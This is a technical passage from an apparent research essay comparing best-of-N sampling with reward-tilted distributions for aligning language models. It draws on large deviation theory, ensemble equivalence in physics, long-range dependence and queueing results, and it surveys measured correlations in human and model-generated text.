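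Another option is to keep N fixed and randomise the selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method in which each draw's chance of selection grows exponentially with its reward. The paper notes that, for a fixed number of draws, ordinary best-of-N is not guaranteed in general to approximate the tilted distribution. In its example, three outputs have probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, and best-of-N stays well below the best trade-off until about 50 draws. In the two-type source, soft selection at β = 0.5 would choose the types in the right proportions only with enough draws to include the risky responses near 0.625.

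### Non-equivalent ensembles in physics

Physicists call this failure non-equivalence of ensembles. Here too, best-of-N corresponds to the microcanonical ensemble and the tilted distribution to the canonical one, with reward in place of energy and β set by the temperature. A macrostate is a large-scale description of the system, such as its magnetisation or, for a response, its type and average reward. Entropy as a function of energy measures how many detailed configurations have a given energy. It corresponds to −J, so a concave entropy corresponds to a convex J.

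In *Large Deviation Principles and Complete Equivalence and Nonequivalence Results*, Ellis, Haven and Turkington proved that whether the two ensembles have the same typical macrostates depends on concavity. In terms of J, this depends on whether a straight line can touch the graph at s without rising above it anywhere.

- If some line touches the graph only at s, the ensembles are fully equivalent there, and one tilt makes the same macrostates typical.
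- If every such line also touches the graph elsewhere, they are partially equivalent. The tilt then makes other macrostates typical too.
- If no such line exists, they are non-equivalent. The typical macrostates at s are not typical under any tilt.

In the example, the line with slope 0.5 touches J at both 0.125 and 0.625, and no line touches it in between. Best-of-N with δ = 0.125 returns mostly steady responses with an average of 0.25, and no tilt makes such responses typical.

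Equivalence fails in only one direction. Ellis and colleagues showed that every typical macrostate of the canonical ensemble is also typical in the microcanonical ensemble at some energy. *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* explains that this holds because the canonical ensemble is an exact mixture of microcanonical ones at different energies. Similarly, the tilted distribution is a mixture of reference distributions conditioned on different rewards, which is why a random N, but not a fixed one, can reproduce it.

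The jump at β = 0.5 corresponds to a first-order phase transition, such as boiling. Heating water at its boiling point turns more of it into steam without raising the temperature. Similarly, in the two-type source, increasing the budget from 0.031 to 0.281 makes more of the responses risky instead of steady while β stays at 0.5.

Systems with long-range interactions, such as gravitating particles, can have non-concave entropies because they do not separate into nearly independent parts. The two halves of a response here are similarly linked because they share one type. Ellis and colleagues cite a model of a rotating fluid over uneven ground in which entropy is non-concave over more than half of its domain. But neither long-range interactions nor hidden types always make entropy non-concave.

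### When one type dominates

If one type has the higher reward curve at every budget, best-of-N and tilting both select it and agree again. A Gaussian type with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the curve μ + σ√(2δ). Two such curves cross at a positive budget only if the type with the lower mean has the larger standard deviation.

*The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) includes an example, credited to Ioffe, in which the two types have equal standard deviations. A fair coin adds either 1 or −1 to an average of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The rate function is (s − 1)²/2 for positive s and (s + 1)²/2 for negative s, so it is not convex between −1 and 1. The log-moment function is β²/2 + |β|, with its only corner at β = 0. Any positive tilt therefore selects the type with mean 1 when m is large, and so does best-of-N at any positive budget. Tilting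 and best-of-N agree because the rate function is convex above s = 1.

Even if the curves cross, they may do so at a divergence too large to reach. If the risky type's standard deviation were 0.6 instead of 1.5, the curves would cross at 12.5 nats per token. That is more than the 11.8 nats needed to force one particular token out of 128,000 equally likely ones.

In the original example, best-of-1,000 on 1,000-token responses has a budget of at most 0.007, well below the range where the methods disagree. For 100-token responses, 23 samples are enough to reach that range. The disagreement is therefore easier to reach with short responses, though the limiting formulas are also less accurate for them.

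The methods differ only if the choice of type is also permanent. Suppose instead that the source changes type once, at a uniformly random position. Best-of-N can then return a single response that is steady for five-eighths of its length and risky for the rest, with averages of 0.125 and 0.625 in the two parts. This response has an overall average of 0.3125 and appears among exp(0.125m) draws. J becomes convex, with a straight segment between 0.125 and 0.625, and the methods agree.

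Yet the log-moment function is the same in both cases. As *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* explains, this function determines only the convex envelope of J, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above J. The best possible trade-off between reward and divergence therefore doesn't determine whether best-of-N can achieve it.

Rare changes of type restore agreement only in longer responses. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the type, one change at a given point adds about 9 nats of divergence. At an average reward of 0.25, the change then removes at most 0.031 nats per token, so it reduces total divergence only over more than roughly 300 tokens.

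### Early commitments in language models

Recent studies show that single tokens can redirect a response, but they disagree about how early this happens. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews evidence that models commit to an answer at the first decoding step. It also describes earlier work that continued the response from each of the most probable first tokens and found reasoning paths that a model would miss if it always chose the most probable token. However, in the paper's own open-ended tests, a generic opening phrase did not help models recall facts, so the first words seem to matter only when they carry information about the answer.

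Other studies look for forking tokens, which strongly affect the rest of the text. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a model compares two financial values. The outcome depends on three tokens: one fixes what the first value means, another fixes the year of the second, and the last determines whether the values match. The model is highly certain about the other tokens, which have very little influence on the result.

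*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows similar forks in three grade-school mathematics problems attempted by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. In one, the unmodified model writes a comma after "There are 4 friends" and later leaves out the birthday host. Reducing the model's preference for common tokens makes "invited" the top choice instead, and the solution then counts the host and reaches the right answer. The paper offers these cases as illustrations and does not test whether the diverging token caused the difference.

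*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) gives evidence against the idea that a single early choice governs the whole response. In problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, 83% of forking points fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. Branching very early often reduced accuracy. The forking tokens were mostly variables, numbers and operators, so a solution may go right or wrong at many points.

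A late choice can still make J non-convex if it governs a fixed share of the response. If the first half of every response is steady and the source draws a type only for the second half, the tilted reward still jumps at β = 0.5, but only from 0.125 to 0.375. If a response instead contains many choices that each affect a short stretch, their effects average out and J can be convex again. None of these studies measured how reward varies within each branch. That measurement would show whether the reward curves cross at budgets used in alignment.

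## Correlations that decay as a power law

If a hidden type governs a whole response, the response's first and last tokens stay correlated however long it is. In a small Markov chain, the correlation usually disappears within a few dozen tokens. Long-range dependence lies between these cases, with correlations that fade to zero slowly, as a power of the distance between tokens. Best-of-N and tilting agree on some sources of this kind and disagree on others, even when the correlations follow the same power law.

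### The Hurst exponent

Suppose the rewards of two tokens at distance k have autocovariance C(k) = c k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. Putting this into the formula for the variance of a sum gives, for large m,

variance of total reward ≈ 2c m^(2−γ) / ((1−γ)(2−γ)).

The variance grows as m^(2H), where H is the Hurst exponent, so here H = 1 − γ/2. Independent tokens have H = 1/2, as do Markov chains with positive variance per token. A permanent hidden type that changes the average reward gives H = 1. For Gaussian sequences, *Persistence probabilities for stationary increment processes* (2016) defines long-range dependence as H > 1/2.

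The standard deviation of the average reward is proportional to m^(H−1). This goes to zero whenever H < 1, so rewards still concentrate, but slowly. If the total reward has variance m^(2H), the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 for independent tokens and 0.16 for H = 0.8.

### The price of reward when rewards are Gaussian

For Gaussian rewards the price of reward has an exact formula. Let the total reward R have mean M and variance V = m^(2H) under the reference model. Tilting multiplies its density by a constant times exp(βR), and completing the square gives another Gaussian density with the same variance and mean M + βV. The divergence between the two Gaussians is

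(βV)² / (2V) = β²V/2.

This is also the divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, because tilting leaves the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward unchanged. To raise the average reward by ε, the total must rise by mε, so βV = mε. Substituting this gives

KL = (mε)² / (2V) = ε² m^(2−2H) / 2.

The small-budget rule for Markov chains is therefore exact for Gaussian rewards at any budget.

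The table gives the divergence in nats needed to raise the average by half of one token's standard deviation (ε = 0.5).

| H | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 125,000 |
| 0.6 | 198 | 7,890 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 498 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

For 10,000 independent tokens, this improvement would require e^1,250 samples, far more than any sampling method could draw. With H = 0.8, it takes about 5 nats, or about 145 samples.

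### Choosing N for the changed speed

Balasundaram and Rameshwar set N = exp(mδ), which is far too many samples when the text has long memory. At δ = 0.01 and H = 0.8, the tilted distribution's average reward rises by 2.2 standard deviations for 10,000 tokens and by 8.9 for 1,000,000. For independent tokens, the rise is 0.14 at both lengths. A Gaussian reward has no maximum, so the gain keeps growing with length, but a bounded reward would soon reach its maximum.

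The formula for the divergence gives the right scale. The probability of an average near ε above the mean falls as exp(−m^(2−2H) ε²/2), which is a large deviation principle with speed m^(2−2H) instead of m. The matching number of samples is

N = exp(δ m^(2−2H)).

The best of N Gaussian draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With this choice of N, the gain in average reward is approximately

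m^(H−1) × √(2δ m^(2−2H)) = √(2δ).

Tilting with the same budget gains exactly √(2δ), so the two methods' gains agree to leading order. The closeness lemma then implies that KL(π_N ‖ q_β) / m^(2−2H) goes to zero.

The divisor has to change along with N. Dividing by m would be too lenient, because each method's total divergence from the reference model is now negligible compared with m.

The undivided divergence between the methods grows like (1−H) log m, or 0.2 log m for H = 0.8, compared with ½ log m for independent tokens. In the example with 145 samples, it is about 0.64 nats. The rewards agree less closely at this size, since best-of-145 raises the average by 0.42 and tilting by 0.50. Best-of-N needs about 750 samples to raise it by 0.50.

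Long memory therefore makes ordinary sample sizes much more useful. Best-of-1,000 on 10,000-token responses raises the average by 0.51 standard deviations when H = 0.8, but by only 0.03 when tokens are independent. As responses get longer, the advantage in total divergence grows, but the gain from a fixed number of samples still shrinks. At 1,000,000 tokens, best-of-1,000 raises the average by 0.20 standard deviations when H = 0.8.

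### Results from queueing theory

The changed speed comes from research on computer networks. In the early 1990s, measurements of Ethernet traffic suggested long-range dependence, and engineers wanted to know how often a queue of data would overflow. *Large deviations and overflow probabilities for the general single-server queue, with applications* (Duffield and O'Connell, 1993) allows the workload to satisfy a large deviation principle with a speed other than the elapsed time t. The workload corresponds to the total reward here. For Gaussian workloads, the speed is t² divided by the variance at time t. For fractional Brownian motion, the standard Gaussian model with variance t^(2H), this is t^(2−2H). The probability that the queue exceeds b then falls as exp(−constant × b^(2−2H)), which for H = 0.8 is much slower than exponential.

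In *Logarithmic asymptotics for the supremum of a stochastic process*, Duffy, Lewis and Sullivan (2003) found a gap in the proof's step from the workload at one time to the longest queue over all times. The gap does not affect fractional Brownian motion. It also does not matter here, because comparing alignment methods requires only the distribution of total reward at one length.

The formula also holds in the limit for some non-Gaussian rewards. In *Clustering of large deviations in moving average processes*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2023) studied sequences in which each value is a weighted sum of independent random shocks, and a shock from k steps ago has a weight of about k^(−α). For α between 1/2 and 1, this gives H = 3/2 − α, so α = 0.7 gives H = 0.8. The shocks can have any distribution for which the average of exp(t × shock) is finite for every t, such as a bounded one. They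 prove that the log-moment function of the sum, rescaled by the changed speed, approaches s²/2, the same function as for Gaussian rewards. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem then gives a large deviation principle with rate ε²/2, which implies, as before, that best-of-N and tilting agree.

Only the variance matters because a high average requires only a small change in each shock. With α = 0.7, the tilt on a shock shrinks like m^(−0.3) as responses get longer. A weak tilt raises a shock's mean in proportion to its variance, and the rest of the shock's distribution has a negligible effect. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky describe these high averages as moderate deviations rather than large deviations. With short memory, the tilt does not shrink, so the whole distribution of the shocks affects how much divergence a given reward requires.

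Chang, Yao and Zajic (1999), in *Large deviations, moderate deviations, and queues with long-range dependent input*, obtained long memory by applying a fractional integral to a process without long memory. A fractional integral is a weighted sum over the past with power-law weights. They derived a moderate deviation principle for the resulting process from one for the original, and showed that the most likely path to a large queue is curved, rather than straight as it is with short-range dependence.

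The same curvature appears in aligned responses with Gaussian rewards. At a fraction u of the way through a response, tilting raises the expected reward of a token by

ε H (u^(2H−1) + (1−u)^(2H−1)).

For H = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, this is 0.40 at either end and 0.53 in the middle. A token in the middle has correlated neighbours on both sides, so raising its reward also raises the rewards of many other tokens. In the two-state Markov chain, the end effect covered about 20 tokens regardless of the response's length, but here it extends over the whole response.

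High average rewards also tend to persist in later text. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky proved that when the average over n steps exceeds ε, windows that start slightly later very probably exceed it too. The number of steps before a window fails to exceed ε grows as a power of n (n^0.75 for α = 0.7). Their theorem requires the shocks to match some moments of a Gaussian distribution (the first four for α = 0.7). With short memory, the number of later windows that also exceed ε stays finite as n grows. For Gaussian rewards with H = 0.8, if best-of-N selects a 10,000-token response with an average reward of 0.5 and the reference model continues it without further selection, the next 10,000 tokens have an expected average of 0.26.

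### One long good stretch

Power-law correlations can also come from stretches of very uneven length. One example is a source that alternates between good stretches, where every token has a reward of 1, and bad stretches, where every token has a reward of −1. The lengths are independent, and each stretch lasts at least ℓ tokens with probability ℓ^(−1.4), where the exponent 1.4 is called the tail index. A stretch lasts 3.1 tokens on average, but the variance of its length is infinite. A response starts at a random point in a long text from this source.

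Two tokens a large distance k apart are in the same stretch with probability about 0.8 k^(−0.4). The exponent is 0.4 instead of 1.4 because a randomly chosen token is more likely to fall in a long stretch than in a short one. Tokens in different stretches are about equally likely to have equal or opposite rewards, so the autocorrelation is also about 0.8 k^(−0.4). This gives γ = 0.4 and H = 0.8, as in the Gaussian example. *Heavy Tails and Long Range Dependence in On/Off Processes* (Heath, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1998) shows that heavy-tailed stretches produce such slowly decaying correlations.

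However, high averages arise differently. A response has an average of 0.5 if one good stretch fills half of it and the rest is ordinary text with an average near zero. A response of m tokens contains about m/6.2 good stretches, and each is that long with a probability of order m^(−1.4). The probability that at least one is long enough is therefore of order

m × m^(−1.4) = m^(−0.4).

So best-of-N needs on the order of m^0.4 samples, which grows as a power of the length m rather than exponentially. The table compares this with the Gaussian source of variance m^1.6. Both sample-size columns omit constant factors.

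| Tokens m | Gaussian source, exp(m^0.4/8) | Good and bad stretches, m^0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 145 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10¹³ | 250 |

The constants do not change the conclusion. With the stretch lengths given above, about one response in 54 has an average reward of at least 0.5 at 10,000 tokens, and about one in 340 at 1,000,000. The total reward has a variance of about 1.7 m^1.6, slightly more than in the Gaussian example. A Gaussian source with the same variance would need about 19 samples at 10,000 tokens and 140 million at 1,000,000. The two sources therefore need similar numbers of samples at the shorter length, where the Gaussian one can need fewer, but very different numbers at the longer length.

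### A jump and a straight line

For the source with stretches, the natural unit of divergence is log m. A total budget of κ log m nats gives N = m^κ. If κ < 0.4, best-of-N almost never draws a response in which a good stretch fills a fixed share of the length, and its average reward tends to zero as m grows. If κ > 0.4, it almost always draws a response that is good from beginning to end, so its average reward tends to the maximum of 1.

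The constrained optimum can instead use a mixture. It makes a fraction w of responses good throughout and leaves the others as they were. The first group has a divergence of about 0.4 log m, so the mixture's divergence is about 0.4w log m. Setting this equal to κ log m gives w = κ/0.4, and the average reward is therefore

κ/0.4 for κ ≤ 0.4,

a straight line from 0 to 1. This is the concave envelope of the jump, as with permanent types, and no distribution within the budget can do better to leading order.

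In large deviation terms, the speed is log m and the rate function is zero at an average of 0 and 0.4 at every other average between −1 and 1. This function is not convex. For κ < 0.4, the identity behind the closeness lemma gives

KL(π_N ‖ q_β) / log m → κ,

so the methods disagree at every positive budget below the threshold. Above the threshold both have an average reward near 1, but the budget exceeds the ceiling, which here is the divergence needed to make every response good throughout, so KL(π_N ‖ q_β) is infinite.

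At a finite length the jump is gradual. The table gives approximate average rewards for responses of 1,000,000 tokens, calculated from the probability of one long stretch. The optimal policy is allowed a divergence of log N nats. The last two columns give best-of-N's gain as a share of the optimal gain, for this source and for a Gaussian one.

| Samples N | Best-of-N | Optimum | Share | Share with Gaussian rewards |
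|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 21% | 75% |
| 63 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 38% | 81% |
| 250 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 65% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 89% |

With 16 samples, tilting could achieve more than four times the reward of best-of-N at the same divergence. Yet KL(π_N ‖ q_β) is only about 2 nats, because a small total divergence can move a lot of probability onto responses that are only moderately rare. The variance does not indicate how large the gain from tilting could be. For this source, the small-budget rule predicts a gain of only 0.19 from the same 2.8 nats.

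### What theorems cover the stretches

The closest published theorem on the probability of a high average is in Dedecker, Gouëzel and Merlevède (2016), *Large and moderate deviations for bounded functions of slowly mixing Markov chains*. It covers Markov chains whose expected future values approach their long-run averages at a rate of n^(1−p), where p > 1. The source with stretches can be written as a Markov chain if the state records the current stretch's type and how many tokens remain in it. This chain has infinitely many states, so the theorem of Balasundaram and Rameshwar does not apply.

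For p between 1 and 2, Dedecker and colleagues show that a sum of n bounded values differs from its mean by at least x with probability at most a constant times n x^(−p). Setting x = εn and p = 1.4 gives an upper bound of order n^(−0.4), which matches the estimate from one long stretch. They also construct chains that show the exponent cannot be improved in general. The result holds because the chain's excursions away from a fixed state are independent, so their lengths behave like independent variables with a heavy tail.

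Horii, Lefevere and Nemoto (2021), in *Large time asymptotic of heavy tailed renewal processes*, studied a closely related event, in which far fewer waiting times than usual fit into a period of length t because one of them takes up much of the period. They simulated power-law waiting times with tail indices of 2 and 2.5, and found that the probability of this event was roughly proportional to t times the probability that one waiting time exceeds t. They did not prove this formula. With a tail index of 1.4, which they did not simulate, it would again give t^(−0.4).

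Other theorems apply to almost any distribution of stretch lengths, but the disagreement does not appear at the speed they use. Lefevere, Mariani and Zambotti (2010), in *Large deviations for renewal processes*, proved a large deviation principle for the average payoff of a process with arbitrary waiting times, at the usual speed, which is the length of the period. Zamparo (2021), in *Large deviation principles for renewal-reward processes*, derived upper and lower bounds at this speed with convex rate functions, also without any condition on the waiting times. For the source with stretches, the rate at speed m is zero for every average from −1 to 1, because m^(−0.4) is not exponentially small. This rate function is convex on that interval, but it has the same value for an ordinary response and a perfect one. Every positive budget per token is also above the ceiling at which the optimum becomes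 perfect, so the general argument for agreement does not apply.

None of these papers discusses alignment. The jump in best-of-N, the linear optimum and the divergence between them are calculations based on the probability of one long stretch.

### Disagreement without long-range dependence

The two methods can differ even when the lengths of stretches don't follow a power law. Duffy and colleagues give an example in which each stretch exceeds ℓ tokens with a probability of about exp(−ℓ^V), for some V between 0 and 1. Long stretches are much rarer than under a power law, and the correlations decay fast enough for their sum to converge. The variance of the total reward therefore grows in proportion to m, and H = 1/2, as for independent tokens.

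With rewards of 1 and −1 as before, their large deviation principle has speed m^V and rate function |s|^V. The most likely way to get an average of s is again one stretch of length sm. Since V is less than 1, doubling the length of a stretch less than doubles its negative log-probability, so the rate function is not convex and best-of-N falls below the optimum.

With V = 1/2 and 10,000 tokens, best-of-N needs, to leading order, a divergence of √5,000 ≈ 71 nats for an average of 0.5 and 100 nats for an average of 1. At 71 nats, the optimum makes 71% of responses good throughout and has an average of 0.71. The divergence between the two methods is about 21 nats. They differ more than in the power-law example, but only at divergence budgets that no one could reach by sampling.

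Conversely, combining many sources with heavy-tailed stretches can restore Gaussian behaviour. Taqqu, Willinger and Sherman (1997), in *Proof of a fundamental result in self-similar traffic modeling*, proved that the sum of many such sources can be long-range dependent in the same way as fractional Brownian motion, with H = (3 − a)/2 for a tail index a between 1 and 2, so a = 1.4 again gives H = 0.8. If a reward adds up many independent features of a text, each with its own good and bad stretches, a long stretch in one feature barely changes the total. Moderate gains then come from small shifts in many features and require close to the same divergence as in the Gaussian case. If one feature dominates the reward, a single long stretch in that feature is enough to produce a moderate gain.

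## Dependence measured in real and generated text

Researchers have been finding long-range dependence in human text for more than thirty years and in model output for about ten. Nearly all of their measurements are of letters, words or token probabilities, but the trade-off between reward and divergence depends on correlations between rewards.

### Letters and words in novels

In *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (2012), Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti converted ten novels into sequences of ones and zeros, for example with 1 for a vowel and 0 for any other symbol. They then measured how the variance of the number of ones in a window grows with the window's length t, for windows of up to 1% of the book. If the symbols were independent, the variance would grow in proportion to t. For vowels in *War and Peace*, it grew as t^1.55, which corresponds to a Hurst exponent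 of H ≈ 0.78. For the other nine novels, the power of t was between 1.18 and 1.61.

Shuffling the gaps between successive occurrences of a letter or word helps show where its long-range correlations come from, because it keeps the lengths of the gaps but destroys their order. In *War and Peace*, shuffling removed the correlations for the letter "e" but left them almost unchanged for the word "prince". The correlations for "prince" therefore come mainly from the very uneven lengths of its gaps. The word appears often while the story follows a prince and then disappears for many pages. A letter occurs in many different words, which break up the long gaps but preserve the correlation.

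The letter "e" therefore resembles the Gaussian source, in which many small shifts add up, and "prince" resembles the source with good and bad stretches. The variance of the count of "prince" grows as t^1.68, which would correspond to a tail index of 1.32 if the gaps between occurrences were independent. This is close to the 1.4 in the earlier example. A reward that penalised "prince" could then produce long good stretches, where best-of-N falls short of the optimum. Rewarding the word would not produce them, because long gaps make low counts likely but not high ones.

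### Mutual information and Markov models

Most other studies measure the mutual information between two symbols at distance k, which is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their separate ones:

I(k) = Σ P(a, b) log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ).

The mutual information I(k) between two symbols a distance k apart is zero only if the symbols are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence between them. When the dependence is weak, I(k) is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation. Mutual information that falls as k^(−0.4) therefore corresponds to correlations that fall as k^(−0.2).

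Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, analysed *Moby Dick* and Grimm's Tales, each more than a million letters long. Between 25 and 1,000 letters, I(k) fell as k^(−0.37) towards a constant. They attributed the constant to the finite length of the texts. In their fit, the power-law part is less than half of the constant at 25 letters and about a tenth of it at 1,000. The data scattered by 20–40% beyond 100 letters. *Entropy, Transinformation and Word Distribution of Information-Carrying Sequences*, which also covers *Moby Dick*, reports no sign of correlations at distances far above 100 letters.

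If the power law is real, it rules out a large class of models. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that mutual information falls exponentially in every irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain with finitely many states. The probability of going from a to b in k steps differs from the long-run probability of b by a term that shrinks like |λ₂|^k, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Mutual information depends on the square of this difference, so it falls like |λ₂|^(2k). In a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, λ₂ is 0.8 and the mutual information falls like 0.64^k. The result extends to hidden Markov models, because two tokens can't share more information than the hidden states that produced them.

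The theorem applies to distances much longer than the chain's memory. Lin and Tegmark acknowledge that a chain whose states record the last 1,000 symbols could follow a power law up to that distance. But even with an alphabet of only four symbols, such a chain would need about 10⁶⁰² parameters. Language models are formally chains of this kind, but they avoid needing so many parameters by computing the probabilities instead of storing them in a table.

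Lin and Tegmark also showed that a simple grammar can produce a power law. The grammar starts with one symbol, replaces it with several new ones, and repeats this for each new symbol, so the text forms the bottom row of a tree. If every symbol has two children, tokens at distance k are typically about 2 log₂ k steps apart in the tree. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, the correlation at distance k is about 0.8^(2 log₂ k) = k^(−0.64), which gives H ≈ 0.68. In a chain, the same factor produces short memory because tokens at distance k are k steps apart, so the correlation falls exponentially, as 0.8^k.

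Their evidence from real text was weaker. Mutual information fell roughly as a power law in samples of Wikipedia, a French corpus and articles from Slate, but they noted that the long-range part came mostly from poems in the French sample and from HTML-like markup in the Wikipedia sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced the Wikipedia result but disputed that it holds for ordinary text. In two other datasets, mutual information fell exponentially and almost levelled off after about 10 characters.

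Measurements on a much larger corpus may explain the disagreement. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured mutual information between characters in C4, a collection of more than 365 million web documents. The mutual information fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, then decreased with distance k as k^(−0.12) over at least a hundredfold range. This is a drop by a factor of only 1.7 between 10 and 1,000 characters, which could easily look flat in a small corpus. In English Wikipedia the mutual information was lower and seemed to drop more sharply beyond 1,000 characters.

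Scheibner and colleagues also measured how many bits language models need to encode the next character, given the text before it. In C4 and Wikipedia, this number was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, while in poetry it seemed to level off. If direct dependencies had a maximum range, the number would stop falling at that range. A hidden variable that stays fixed for the whole text, such as its subject, could also explain the decline, since a longer passage identifies the variable more precisely. But they point out that the text would then have to be almost predictable once the variable was known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character.

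The table converts the main results to Hurst exponents. For mutual information, the conversion is a calculation that uses the square rule above.

| Human text | Quantity | Reported result | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | Vowels | Variance grows as t^1.55 | 0.78 |
| Nine other novels | Vowels | Variance grows as t^1.18 to t^1.61 | 0.59–0.81 |
| *War and Peace* | The word "prince" | Variance grows as t^1.68 | 0.84 |
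| *Moby Dick*, Grimm's Tales | Pairs of letters | Mutual information falls as k^(−0.37) | 0.91 |
| C4 web pages | Pairs of characters | Mutual information falls as k^(−0.12) | 0.97 |

Two other studies give values near 0.7. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) reports a median H of 0.70 for the log-probabilities that language models assign to tokens in human text, and about 0.5 for a dataset of mathematics problems. *Quantifying origin and character of long-range correlations in narrative texts* (2014) gives 0.65 to 0.70 for three Spanish-language novels. All these numbers describe different quantities, so they need not agree. At long distances, mutual information decays at the rate set by the most slowly decaying feature of the text, which helps explain why it gives the highest values.

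### Two tokens or two blocks

Two distant tokens can share very little information even when the blocks of text around them share a lot, because a block contains many weak clues. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) argue in *L²M* that measuring long-range dependence between pairs of tokens can therefore be misleading, so they studied the mutual information between the two halves of a passage.

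Chen and colleagues give the example of a text in which every token repeats the first. If the first token is equally likely to be any of M tokens, the two halves of the text share only log M nats of information, however long they are, because all they have in common is which token is repeated. Any two single tokens also share log M nats at any distance, so the long-range dependence looks extremely strong when measured between pairs of tokens. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of Gaussian sequences in which the dependence between single variables decays as the same power law. The information shared by the two halves grows as a power of length in one family and only as the logarithm of length in the other.

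The block version of dependence, the information shared between two parts of a passage, was measured in real text by comparing how well Meta's Llama 3.1 405B predicts the second half of a passage with and without the first half. In Wikipedia and in books published before 1919, the shared information grew as a power of passage length over thousands of tokens. For passages split into unequal parts, the fitted powers range from about 0.6 to 0.83, and the fits give roughly 500 nats for a passage of 1,000 tokens. The true power may be higher, because a model that uses long contexts imperfectly misses some of the shared information.

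This growth conflicts with one of the earlier conditions for best-of-N and tilting to agree. If the influence of the past on the next token had a finite sum B over all distances, two blocks could share at most B nats of information, so growth without limit rules out a finite sum. But it is compatible with the weaker condition of Cuneo and colleagues, which allows the penalty for connecting two passages to increase with their length, as long as it increases more slowly than the length does.

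However, block information is a poor guide to the dependence between rewards. The rewards of the two halves can't share more information than the halves do, but this limit is far too high to be useful. Even two Gaussian rewards with a correlation of 0.9 share only 0.83 nats. The 500 nats could consist entirely of names, spelling and vocabulary that don't affect the reward.

### Generated text at different temperatures

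In model output, the form of the correlations depends on the sampling temperature T. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated texts with a 160-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, labelled each word with its part of speech, and measured correlations between proper nouns over about 1,000 words.

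- At T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off at a positive value, because the texts fell into repeated patterns.
- At T = 1, it fell as k^(−0.2), which corresponds to H = 0.9.
- At T = 1.6, it fell faster, and the text was incomprehensible.

They interpret this as a phase transition near T = 1, the temperature at which the model's text most resembles human text. Larger models and models trained on other languages behaved similarly.

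In *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, write long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*, and measured the similarity of word vectors at different distances in the text. Below a temperature (T) of about 0.8, the texts became periodic. For Qwen at T = 0.7, a power law fitted the similarities better than an exponential at distances up to 600 words. When the fit extended to 6,000 words, no temperature gave a clear power law. Mikhaylovskiy concludes that power-law correlations between T = 0.7 and T = 1 reach no further than about 2,000 words.

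Changing the temperature doesn't always change the form of the decay. Kühn and Rosenow (*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, 2026) sampled 1,024-token texts from an artificial grammar whose exact next-token probabilities they could calculate, so training errors played no part. Mutual information followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and only the strength and exponent changed. They explain that temperature affects how strongly neighbouring symbols in the tree depend on each other, but distance in the tree still grows as the logarithm of distance in the text. The plateau in Pythia's output must therefore involve something other than a fixed hierarchy and temperature.

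*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) compares human articles with more than 240,000 paired articles generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, using H calculated from token log-probabilities. At temperature 1, larger base models came closer to the human values, but H was higher on average in model text and varied more from one setting to another. Instruction tuning raised H further at temperatures below 1.

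The exponents are similar at T = 1 but not equal, and the similarity holds over a limited range. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner cut every article to 400 tokens and warn that this makes their estimates less accurate. The longer texts in the other studies came from small models. Whether current models keep human-like exponents over thousands of tokens is unknown.

### Entropy along a response

The entropy of a language model's next-word predictions can also rise as it generates text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed this for GPT-2 and an older recurrent network. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average loss per token on human text stayed level or fell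 slightly, so the rise comes from generation. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally produces a rare token it saw only once or twice in training, and this unfamiliar context makes its later predictions less certain.

According to the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in model size shrinks the gap between entropy and loss by only about 11% for prose and half for code. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy, and in the largest models lowers it too far. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar effect using the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Alignment sharply reduces this number early in a response, and step-by-step reasoning extends the reduction to later positions. Dependence measured in a base model may therefore differ from dependence in an instruction-tuned reference model.

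*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that in a long generated response to a given prompt, the average negative log-probability of the tokens is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that same response. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that the two averages also track each other closely in practice. Each token's expected negative log-probability, given the earlier tokens, is the entropy of its next-token distribution, so its actual value differs from that entropy by an amount with mean zero. These differences are uncorrelated even when the tokens depend strongly on each other, so they average out over a long response.

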